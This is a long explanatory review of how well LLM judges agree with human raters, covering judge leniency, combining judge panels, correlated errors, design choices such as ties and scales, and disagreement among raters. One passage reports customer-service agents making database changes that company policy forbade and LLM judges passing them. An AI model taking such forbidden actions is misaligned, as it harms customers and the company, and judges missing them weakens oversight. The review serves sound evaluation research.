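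Im ran 2,160 conversations and had GPT-4.1-mini judge each one twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but agreed with native scoring in only 56.2%. When they disagreed, the judge was nearly always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed.

Native scoring can also be wrong, so two people labelled 120 of the conversations and settled their disagreements. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, native scoring agreed with the human labels on 81.8% of them, and the judge agreed with the human labels on 58.4%. A judge that passed every conversation would have agreed on 56.8%. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%.

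In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent changed the database when the company's policy forbade it. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11. This may have been because it saw shortened transcripts without the policy document, so Im repeated the test with full transcripts, with and without the policy, and with stronger models.

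| Judge, with full transcripts | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |

The policy made no real difference to the weaker model. With the policy, the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught every forbidden change but also rejected most of the correct conversations, so it became stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

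A simple program caught all 11 forbidden changes by comparing whether a task required a change with whether one had occurred. It agreed with people on 76.6% of conversations, but it had part of the answer key, so comparing its score with the judges' isn't fair. It also missed errors in 25 conversations where the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or did so at the wrong time. These results support checking logged actions directly where possible.

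The sample of 11 forbidden changes is small, and one of the two human raters was Im. Policy compliance was hard for the human raters to judge too, and their kappa on it was only 0.31 even after a meeting to clarify the criteria. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well LLM judges assess compliance in general.

### Majority votes and vetoes

Panels can combine their verdicts by a plain or weighted majority vote, as with human ratings. They can also use a minority veto, which rejects an answer if even a small number of judges object.

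The choice matters most when the judges are lenient. Suppose three judges each catch 25% of wrong answers, wrongly reject 4% of correct ones, and make independent errors.

| Rule | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 25% | 4% |
| Majority vote | 16% | 0.5% |
| Veto by any one judge | 58% | 12% |

A majority vote among judges catches fewer wrong answers than a single judge does. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, because adding voters makes a majority less accurate when each voter is usually wrong. A veto catches more wrong answers but also rejects more correct ones.

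Jain and colleagues tested how well these rules, applied to their 14 judges, estimated the share of a model's feedback that was valid. Across the six models with expert labels, the largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge, 14.8 for a majority vote, and 2.8 for a veto by any four judges. The National University of Singapore's project page, AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, highlights these three figures.

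These figures make the veto look more effective than it is. The majority vote's 17.6-point error came from underestimating the share of valid feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, which it put at 75.2% and the experts put at 92.8%, so leniency wasn't the cause. The vote did badly mainly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the rule effectively counted these as rejections. Once the researchers had repaired most of them, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points, which is the fair figure to compare with the veto's 2.8. The researchers also acknowledge that they used the expert labels to choose four as the number of votes for a veto, so the rule might do less well on new data.

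The veto also caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. Its estimates were close because the invalid feedback it passed roughly balanced the 4.5% of valid feedback it rejected. That balance depends on a high share of the feedback being valid. For a model whose feedback was only 70% valid, the same error rates would give an estimate of about 88%. Jain and colleagues reduced the largest error to 1.2 points with a statistical correction based on expert labels.

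The veto's results also suggest that the judges shared errors. If each of 14 judges independently rejected 4% of the valid feedback, four or more would reject the same valid item only about 0.2% of the time, but this happened 4.5% of the time. Either the judges tended to object to the same valid feedback, or some of the expert labels were wrong.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

The value of a panel depends on how far its judges' errors are correlated. Suppose n judges have equally variable errors, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one judge's error. For independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much:

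effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine judges with r = 0.5, this is 9/5, or 1.8.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges, where r is the correlation between the judges' errors. If r is 0.5, the limit is two.

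Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, and a label counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

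The results were similar on two other sets of sentences (2.4 and 2.5 votes) and on the preference pairs of RewardBench (2.0). Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

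Kohli estimates that ten human votes on the same sentences are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, so people share errors too, but much less than the models do. This comparison favours people because the reference label is their own most common answer, so they can't nearly all be wrong on any item. Many of the sentences are also ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

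The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the MNLI pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other three datasets, the best single judge clearly beat the panel. But Kohli could identify the best judge only by using the human labels. The average judge was right on about 67.5% of the MNLI pairs, so using the panel still helped avoid the risk of picking a poor judge.

Peer review allows a comparison in which the correct answer isn't just the human raters' own vote on the same item. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight LLMs review 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences and compared them with the recorded human reviews and decisions. Individual LLMs agreed with human reviewers as well as other humans did. But eight LLMs together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times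 as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Together, the LLMs also missed 33–47% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised.

Google recommends running at least two different models and comparing their verdicts. Disagreement is a warning that at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right.

### Discounting correlated judges

Weighting judges by their accuracy doesn't solve this problem. In Kohli's test on MNLI, it raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though the weights came from human labels. The Dawid-Skene model lowered accuracy to 70.7%, probably because it assumes that judges make errors independently.

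Researchers at Amazon tried to model the correlations themselves. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, adapted a model that physicists use to describe magnets. If each judge's vote Jⱼ is 0 or 1, the probability of a set of votes when the true label is y is:

P(votes | y) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Here hⱼ reflects how readily judge j votes 1, and the second sum covers each pair of judges once. Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k vote 1 together more often than their separate habits would predict. Both h and W can depend on the true label. If every W is zero, the judges are independent. The method estimates h and W from the votes alone, in repeated rounds like those of Dawid-Skene. Two judges that nearly always vote together then count for less than two independent ones. Podkopaev (2026) presents this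 idea to a wider audience in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*.

When judges share errors, the minority's answer can be more likely to be correct than the majority's. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges, to which the following version adds invented numbers. Half of the comments are toxic, and each judge correctly classifies 60% of the toxic comments and 60% of the harmless ones. Judges B and C both say "toxic" on 35% of harmless comments, because certain words mislead them both, but on only 20% of toxic ones. Judge A's errors are independent of theirs. If A says "harmless" and B and C say "toxic", the majority says "toxic". But these votes have a probability of 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 if the comment is harmless and 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 if it is toxic. The probability that the comment is harmless is therefore 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.08), or about 72%.

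The researchers tested the method with ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows how often each way of combining their votes gave the correct label.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Same correlations for both labels | Separate correlations for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
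| Whether a summary is correct | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Modelling the correlations added 6 to 10 points to the weighted vote. The gain over the majority vote on summaries was much larger, but weighting alone accounted for nearly 18 points of it, so much of the improvement probably comes from adjusting for how readily each judge answers "correct".

These results seem to conflict with Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome correlated errors. But the two studies used different tasks, and most of the methods Kohli tested don't model the correlations, so both results may be right. *From Many Voices to One* also models correlations between judges, along with features that mislead several of them at once, and Kohli reports that it cut errors by up to 25%. The main comparison by Balasubramanian and colleagues leaves out the best single judge, which often beat the panel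 in Kohli's data, so it's unclear whether a corrected panel is better than one well-chosen judge. Their method also needs enough items to estimate 45 correlations for ten judges, or 90 if the correlations differ by label. They used between 1,000 and 3,000 items.

No rule for combining votes can supply knowledge that all the judges lack. Mueller tried six remedies for the panels of reviewers, including more varied models, reminders about weaknesses they had missed, and instructions not to conform. None made the judgments independent while also improving the panels' scores. For panels that check facts without a reference, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when the judges are likely to have missed the same false claim, then checks those approved claims again, against outside evidence.

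## Which choices in the study design change the result?

The same judge can look excellent in one study and poor in another, even if both studies use good human ratings. A study's conclusion can depend on which AI systems it compares, whether it scores single answers or whole systems, and how it treats ties. The rating scale usually matters less.

### How close the systems are

Developers often use an LLM judge to decide whether a new version of a model is better than the previous one. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, point out that the usual tests of judges don't resemble this task. For pairs of systems with similar performance, every judge they tested had a low correlation with human ratings.

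A standard test can miss this. Suppose people give six systems average scores of 8.1, 8.0, 6.1, 6.0, 4.1 and 4.0. A judge always tells the three quality levels apart but orders the two systems within each level at random.

| Pairs of systems | Number of pairs | Ordered correctly, on average |
|---|---|---|
| From different levels | 12 | 100% |
| From the same level | 3 | 50% |
| All pairs | 15 | 90% |

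Even if the judge reverses all three close pairs, its rank correlation with people is 0.83. A study would probably report that the judge ranks systems well, but the judge would be useless to a developer comparing an old version that scores 8.0 with a new one that scores 8.1.

Any rater would do worse on close systems, though. If a judge's scores for systems contain random error with a standard deviation of e, and the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of s, the correlation between the two is:

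r = s / √(s² + e²)

If a judge's error is 3 points, the correlation is 0.96 among systems whose quality varies by 10 points and 0.55 among systems whose quality varies by 2, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases. A low correlation among systems of similar quality therefore shows that the judge measures small differences poorly, but not that people would do better. To compare the two, researchers need a second group of people to rank the same systems.

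Many benchmarks rank systems by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed reference model. Xu and colleagues found that this works well only for systems within a certain range of ability. One likely reason is that win rates differ little when the reference is much weaker or stronger than the systems being compared. Suppose system A's odds of beating any opponent are 1.5 times system B's. Against a reference as good as B, B wins 50% of the time and A wins 60%. Against a reference so weak that B wins 97% of the time, A wins 98%. With 500 questions, the 10-point gap is about three times its standard error, but the one-point gap is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily disappear by chance.

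### Single answers or whole systems

A judge can rank systems correctly even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose system A answers 80% of questions correctly and system B 60%, and a judge gets a random 30% of its verdicts wrong. It will pass about 62% of A's answers and 54% of B's. The judge still ranks A above B, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 8. This may be why the judges in *EUDAIMONIA* ranked chatbots almost identically while disagreeing about many individual replies.

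Conversely, a judge can be right on most items and still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose two systems each give 1,000 answers, of which 700 and 720 are correct. The judge marks every answer correctly except for 100 wrong answers from the first system, which it accepts because they are well formatted. It is right on 95% of items, but it scores the systems at 80% and 72% and so picks the worse one.

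Studies therefore need to check whether an LLM judge matches human raters on individual labels and on the ranking of systems those labels produce. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which covers search and recommendation, criticises the habit of checking only the ranking. It recommends also comparing the labels for each query and document.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows the opposite problem. In its demonstration with real data, the average score of six judges from six companies has a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, yet every p-value from ordinary significance tests on the judges' scores is badly wrong. A correlation across all items can't show whether the judges are equally strict with each group being compared. The remedy is to have people rate a random sample from each group and to include the judges' measured error in the test.

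Average agreement can also hide failures on the few items that matter most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether LLMs could replace people in finding faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. The LLMs agreed with the majority of a separate group of people on 93.7–95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But the LLMs found only 9–20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

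Only about one pair in 20 was faulty, so approving every pair would also have produced about 95% agreement. The single person wasn't a very good checker either. The majority considered only 16% of the pairs that person flagged faulty, compared with 29% for a panel of three LLMs, which flagged far fewer pairs. F1 on the faulty pairs was 0.24 for the person and 0.16 for the LLM panel.

### Ties

When raters compare two answers, the rule for ties can decide which of two judges ranks higher. Suppose people compare 100 pairs, prefer one answer in 70 of them and call the other 30 ties. Judge X never calls a tie and picks the people's choice in 60 of the 70 pairs. Judge Y picks it in 50, picks the other answer in 5 and calls 15 a tie, and it also recognises 20 of the people's 30 ties. If every pair counts, Y matches people in 70% of pairs and X in 60%. If the study drops the pairs that people called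 ties, X leads by 86% to 71%. If it also drops the pairs that the judge called ties, Y leads by 91% to 86%.

| Rule | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 100 pairs | 60% | 70% |
| Leave out pairs that people called a tie | 86% | 71% |
| Leave out pairs that people or the judge called a tie | 86% | 91% |

The first rule suits a developer who wants to know when two answers are equally good, and the second suits one who must always choose an answer. The third is the least useful on its own, because a judge can score higher by calling difficult pairs ties. Judge Y's 91%, for example, covers only 55 pairs. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, the best-known figure from the MT-Bench study, also uses the third rule.

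Ties also arise when a judge scores each answer separately and researchers then compare the scores. A judge that can give only whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often give two answers the same score, even if it would pick one when shown both. A finer scale reduces the number of ties, but some of the new differences may be noise.

### The rating scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how the grading scale affects both people and models. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so only the range of numbers changed.

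The table shows the intraclass correlation (for absolute agreement) between the students' average score and the LLMs' average score.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxic language (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
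| Truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but its lead over the 0–100 scale is too small to mean much. When Li and colleagues reran Gemini at four temperatures, its agreement with people on the 0–100 scale varied between 0.704 and 0.784 with no clear trend. That spread is several times the overall difference between the two scales.

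The 0–10 scale did worse more consistently, coming last on five benchmarks. But it came first on MT-Bench, and much of the overall drop in agreement came from the six men among the twelve human raters. Their agreement with the LLMs fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, while the women's fell from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on the 0–10 scale. With so few raters, the drop could reflect how two or three of them used the scale rather than a general problem with scoring out of 10.

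The choice of items affected agreement much more than the choice of scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for MT-Bench. For all items together, agreement was 0.853, well above the six benchmarks' average of 0.72, because mixing different kinds of items increases the variation in scores. On MT-Bench, the LLMs' average error was the smallest of the six, at 8.5% of the scale, but the correlation was the lowest, probably because most answers got similar scores.

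In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), LLM judges came slightly closer to human ratings when they used finer scales. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rated about 500 sentences for positivity or toxicity, using four scales and prompts with three levels of detail. The researchers converted all the scores to a 1–7 scale and compared them with the average rating from 10 or 15 people. The average error per sentence was 0.44 points with the finer scales (0–1 with decimals and 0–100) and 0.55 with the coarser ones (1–7 and −3 to 3).

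This doesn't necessarily contradict the other study. Here only the models changed scale, while the people always used 1–7. The examples in the more detailed prompts showed whole numbers for the coarser scales, but an average of 10 or 15 ratings is usually a fraction. Even rounding the exact average to a whole number would produce an error of about 0.25 points on average. The finer scales may have done better partly because they avoid this rounding.

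Judges using the −3 to 3 scale rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they gave harmless sentences a "neutral" 0, which converts to 4 out of 7. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced this error. Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average score by up to 0.93 points, but under most designs the score stayed close to the human average.

In a second test, the same models judged whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions matched the correct answers, with an average accuracy of 96.5%. The score is high mostly because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the models' own verdict as the reference label whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on it. This rule labelled 553 of the 600 items, including 429 on which all combinations agreed, so average accuracy could hardly have been below 90%.

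The test is more informative about how design choices change a judge's mistakes. With the detailed prompt, the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. That is about six answers, since a typical judge made only about 21 errors. Switching models changed this share by up to 56.1 points. Lowering the models' reasoning effort changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency.

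### What the raters can see

An LLM judge may disagree with human raters because it has different information. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* with 110 US Supreme Court cases. Three people with legal training read the Court's opinion together with the dissent, then answered 14 questions about each opinion, such as whether it relied more on the text of the law or on its purpose. They could choose either side or "unknown/hard to say".

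Ten models answered the same questions under two conditions, seeing either both opinions together, as the human raters had, or one opinion at a time. All ten agreed more with the human raters when they saw both opinions, and the leading models then came close to the 69.1% agreement between two human raters. The dissent often attacks the reasoning of the Court's opinion, so reading the two together can help a reader recognise what is distinctive about each.

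The two conditions also differed in their instructions. The prompt with a single opinion told the model to choose "unknown/hard to say" if the evidence was insufficient, but the prompt with both opinions did not. Even with both opinions, the most common disagreement for most models was the model choosing this option when the person chose a side. Some of the gain may therefore come from the missing instruction rather than the extra opinion. A cleaner test would use identical instructions and vary only the number of opinions shown.

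Giving a judge more information doesn't always raise its agreement with people. If the people had read only one opinion, models given both could have noticed things that the people couldn't. In the customer-service test on tau2-bench, adding the company's policy made GPT-5.6 Sol reject far more conversations that people considered correct. Researchers who want to know whether a judge can reproduce human ratings should give the judge and the raters the same material. Giving the judge more may make its verdicts more accurate, but measuring that accuracy requires reference labels from people who also had the extra material.

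### How many items people share

A study has no human baseline unless several people rate some of the same items. But each repeated rating uses money that could have paid for rating a new item. This trade-off is worst where experts are scarce. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of old programming languages such as COBOL, which few people can still assess.

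The number of items rated by a second person affects how reliably a study can compare an LLM judge with people. Suppose people rate 1,000 items, but only 50 get a second rating. If two people agree on 80% of items, the human baseline has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. With 250 second ratings, the margin is about 5 points. The judge's agreement with people has a margin of under 3 points in both cases because it is measured on all 1,000 items. If the judge's true agreement with people is 75%, it would still appear to match or beat the human baseline about 20% of the time with 50 second ratings, and about 4% of the time with 250.

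SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper of the same name, gives similar figures. When pairs of people share only 5% of items, researchers wrongly accept or reject a judge 25% of the time and fail to pick the best of ten judges 65% of the time. The 65% figure is less serious than it sounds, because choosing at random would fail 90% of the time and the judge they pick may be nearly as good as the best one. The summary advises an overlap of about 25% unless a judge is close to the borderline. It also advises spreading the shared items across informative groups, which can halve the number of good judges that researchers wrongly reject.

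Low overlap between raters is less of a problem if each item still has several ratings. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a statistical test for studies in which each person rates only a few items. In simulations, the test's results hardly changed when each person rated one item instead of all of them, but studies with few ratings per item needed more items. A crowd study with hundreds of raters can therefore have a good human baseline even if no two people rated many of the same items.

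*GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test of questions about intelligence reports, used a sensible compromise for a small group of raters. Three analysts each rated about 150 items, 100 shared by all three and 50 unique to each analyst, so about 450 ratings covered 250 items. Full overlap would have covered only 150 items, and no overlap would have covered 450 but left no human baseline.

Whether to rate new items or rate the same ones again depends on what researchers want to measure. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that rating new items can be better, given a large enough budget and certain assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons. This helps when estimating how often a judge agrees with people, but estimating how often people agree with each other requires repeated ratings of the same items.

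Choosing items carefully can also let researchers estimate a judge's reliability with fewer human ratings than a random sample needs. In *Metric Match* (2026), researchers use inexpensive LLM ratings to measure how well the judge agrees with other models across all the items. They then look for a small set of items that gives nearly the same result, and pay people to rate only those. However, a set that represents how models disagree with each other may not represent how they disagree with people, especially if the models share the same mistakes.

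### What a study needs to report

A single agreement figure is hard to interpret without these details:

- Which systems produced the answers, how far apart people rated them, and how the judge did on the closest pairs.
- Agreement on individual items as well as on the ranking of systems, with separate results for each benchmark or criterion. An overall figure of 0.853 told readers of the study of rating scales little about the judges' 0.517 on MT-Bench.
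- How many ties people and the judge each called, and the result with and without them.
- The exact prompt, scale and model version, and what material each rater saw.
- Whether a reliability figure describes one person or an average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), the annotators' grades had an alpha of 0.571, but the reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802. Averaging about three ratings is enough to produce that difference.
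- The number of items that more than one person rated, the number in each category, and confidence intervals. These matter most when a category is rare, as in four of the political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues studied, where people agreed on more than 85% of the texts but alpha was below 0.45.
- Agreement between each pair of people, not only the average. In *GeopoliticalQA*, the three analysts agreed with their colleagues 78%, 69% and 79% of the time on average. These figures imply that two of the analysts agreed with each other on 88% of ratings and with the third on only about 69%. A judge that agreed with each analyst 75% of the time would match the human average, but it would be 13 points below the agreement between the two analysts who shared a standard.

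## What if an item has no single right rating?

A rater who disagrees with the majority may have been careless, may have understood the question differently, or may hold an equally defensible opinion. Researchers who use a majority label treat all three cases as errors. They also mark an LLM judge wrong whenever it gives the minority's answer.

### Why raters disagree

DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, contains examples of all three causes. Its raters read conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, then judged whether the chatbot's last reply was safe (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). In one part of the dataset, the same 123 people in the United States rated all 350 conversations. The other part has 990 conversations and raters from the United States and India.

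Some of the raters were careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

Other disagreements probably came from an unclear task. In a conversation reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), a user says they are fine and the chatbot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to say whether this was unsafe for any reason. The reply could be considerate, or cold if the user is in distress, and the question sets no threshold for how serious a problem must be to count. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where context is missing, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined, and this item seems to have both.

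People can also understand a task in the same way and still disagree. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, found 17 conversations about personal advice that GPT-4 rated safe but most people rated unsafe. The chatbot's answers were harmless, such as recommending open and honest communication in a relationship. Whether a chatbot should give such advice at all is partly a question of values, so clearer instructions could settle it only by choosing a side.

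Researchers can replace careless raters and rewrite unclear instructions, but they first have to know which problem they have. Asking the same people to rate an item again helps, because a slip is less likely to recur than a firmly held opinion. Few studies do this, and the lack of repeat ratings is one reason physicians' disagreement in HealthBench is still mostly unexplained. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from noise. A rater who gave all 350 conversations the same label may have been careless or may have believed they were all safe.

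### What forced choice hides

A single careful rater may find two ratings of an item equally acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the draft cited earlier on gold labels, calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Most studies use a forced choice, which makes the rater pick only one option. If 40% of people call a comment toxic when forced to choose, anywhere from 40% to 100% could accept "toxic" as a reasonable rating.

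Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people and judges to mark every option they consider reasonable, and call the marked options a *response set*. In this invented example, people and two judges rate 100 comments both by choosing a single option and by giving a response set.

| Rater and format | 30 clearly toxic | 50 clearly harmless | 20 borderline | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
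| People, forced choice | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | – |
| Judge A, forced choice | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | 100% |
| Judge B, forced choice | Toxic | Not toxic | Toxic | 80% |
| People, response set | Toxic | Not toxic | Both | – |
| Judge A, response set | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | 80% |
| Judge B, response set | Toxic | Not toxic | Both | 100% |

Judge A is better under forced choice because it resolves borderline cases as people do, but Judge B is better with response sets because it identifies the same borderline cases that people do. A website that wants to hide every comment that could reasonably be called toxic should hide 50, and Judge A would find only 30 of these.

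When people accept different sets of options, Guerdan and colleagues calculate, for each option, the share of people who accept it and the share of the judge's repeated answers that include it. They then average the squared differences between the two shares.

They tested the approach on 11 rating tasks: one on the toxicity of online comments, three on inferences between sentences, and seven on the quality of summaries and conversations. The published study used nine commercial LLMs, while the earlier draft by Guerdan and colleagues lists eight, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large. The researchers picked the best judge according to different agreement measures, then checked how well each chosen judge decided which outputs to hide and estimated how many had a property such as toxicity. Judges picked with standard forced-choice measures did up to 31% worse than those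 picked with response sets.

In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a forced-choice measure as a rater of summary fluency, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate.

The 31% is a maximum, and the results depend on assumptions about people. The models gave both kinds of rating, but the human ratings came from older datasets that used forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how often someone who chose the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of rates, and forced-choice measures became less reliable as the rate rose. They could measure this rate directly for the models, and on fluency it ranged from about 10% for one model to 53% for another. This is good evidence that models resolve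 borderline cases differently from one another. Finding out how far people differ from models would require collecting response sets from people.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the problem where possible by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. The definition matters because "unsure" can mean that both answers are reasonable or that the rater doesn't know. Researchers who already have forced-choice ratings can collect response sets, in which raters mark every reasonable option, for a small sample and use them to adjust the rest. In the experiments, a sample of 100 to 200 ratings worked almost as well as having complete response sets. Response sets may take raters more effort, though, and the method doesn't suit scores on a continuous scale.

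*LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, finds that benchmarks for judging code also fail to account for items with more than one reasonable rating. It adds that an expert's personal preferences can decide which of those ratings becomes the label.

### Comparing whole distributions

Even with forced-choice ratings, researchers can keep more information than a majority label does by comparing the proportions of people and of judge verdicts that fall on each option. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

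JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k) / M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k) / M(k))

P(k) is the share of people who chose option k, Q(k) is the share of the judge's answers that were option k, and M(k) is the average of the two. If P(k) or Q(k) is zero, option k adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose 60% of people call a reply unsafe and a judge calls it unsafe every time. The averages are 80% for "unsafe" and 20% for "safe". The calculation is:

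- People: 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.151
- Judge: 1 × log₂(1 / 0.8) = 0.322
- JSD: (0.151 + 0.322) / 2 = 0.236

Another judge calls the reply unsafe in 40% of its answers, which gives a divergence of only 0.029. The first judge matches the majority label and the second usually doesn't, but the second judge's answers split much more like people's do. Which judge is better depends on whether the user needs a verdict or an estimate of how controversial the reply is.

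Jensen-Shannon divergence treats all options as equally far apart, so it doesn't suit scales well. The earth mover's distance does, because it measures how far ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a scale with K points, it is:

EMD(P, Q) = Σ |P(1) + … + P(k) − Q(1) − … − Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a scale from 1 to 5. The men's ratings were 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women's were 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, so the means don't show that their ratings are spread differently. The shares of men and women who gave a rating at or below 1, 2, 3 and 4 differ by 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. These differences add up to a distance of 1 out of a possible 4.

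These measures can't recover the information lost when raters have to pick one option, and Guerdan and colleagues found that Jensen-Shannon divergence also led to poor choices of judge. The measures also need many raters. If 60% of a population would call a reply unsafe, a panel of five will split 3–2 in that direction only 35% of the time, so a judge that estimated the population perfectly would usually seem wrong.

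### Whose opinion does the judge match?

The part of DICES with 350 conversations has over 100 ratings for each, which largely avoids the problem of small panels. Movva and colleagues correlated GPT-4's yes-or-no ratings with the share of 112 people who called each conversation unsafe. The correlation was 0.59 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for the median person. That person's own vote counted toward the share, but with so many raters this raises the correlation by only about 0.01. The average rating of three randomly chosen people had a higher correlation than GPT-4's, at 0.72.

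In its remaining disagreements with the majority, GPT-4 was more lenient than people about advice and stricter about stereotypes. Of the 21 conversations that only GPT-4 rated unsafe, 15 mostly involved a biased statement that people found harmless or a neutral reply to a hateful user. Random error in the human ratings can't explain this pattern, because the average ratings from two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.95.

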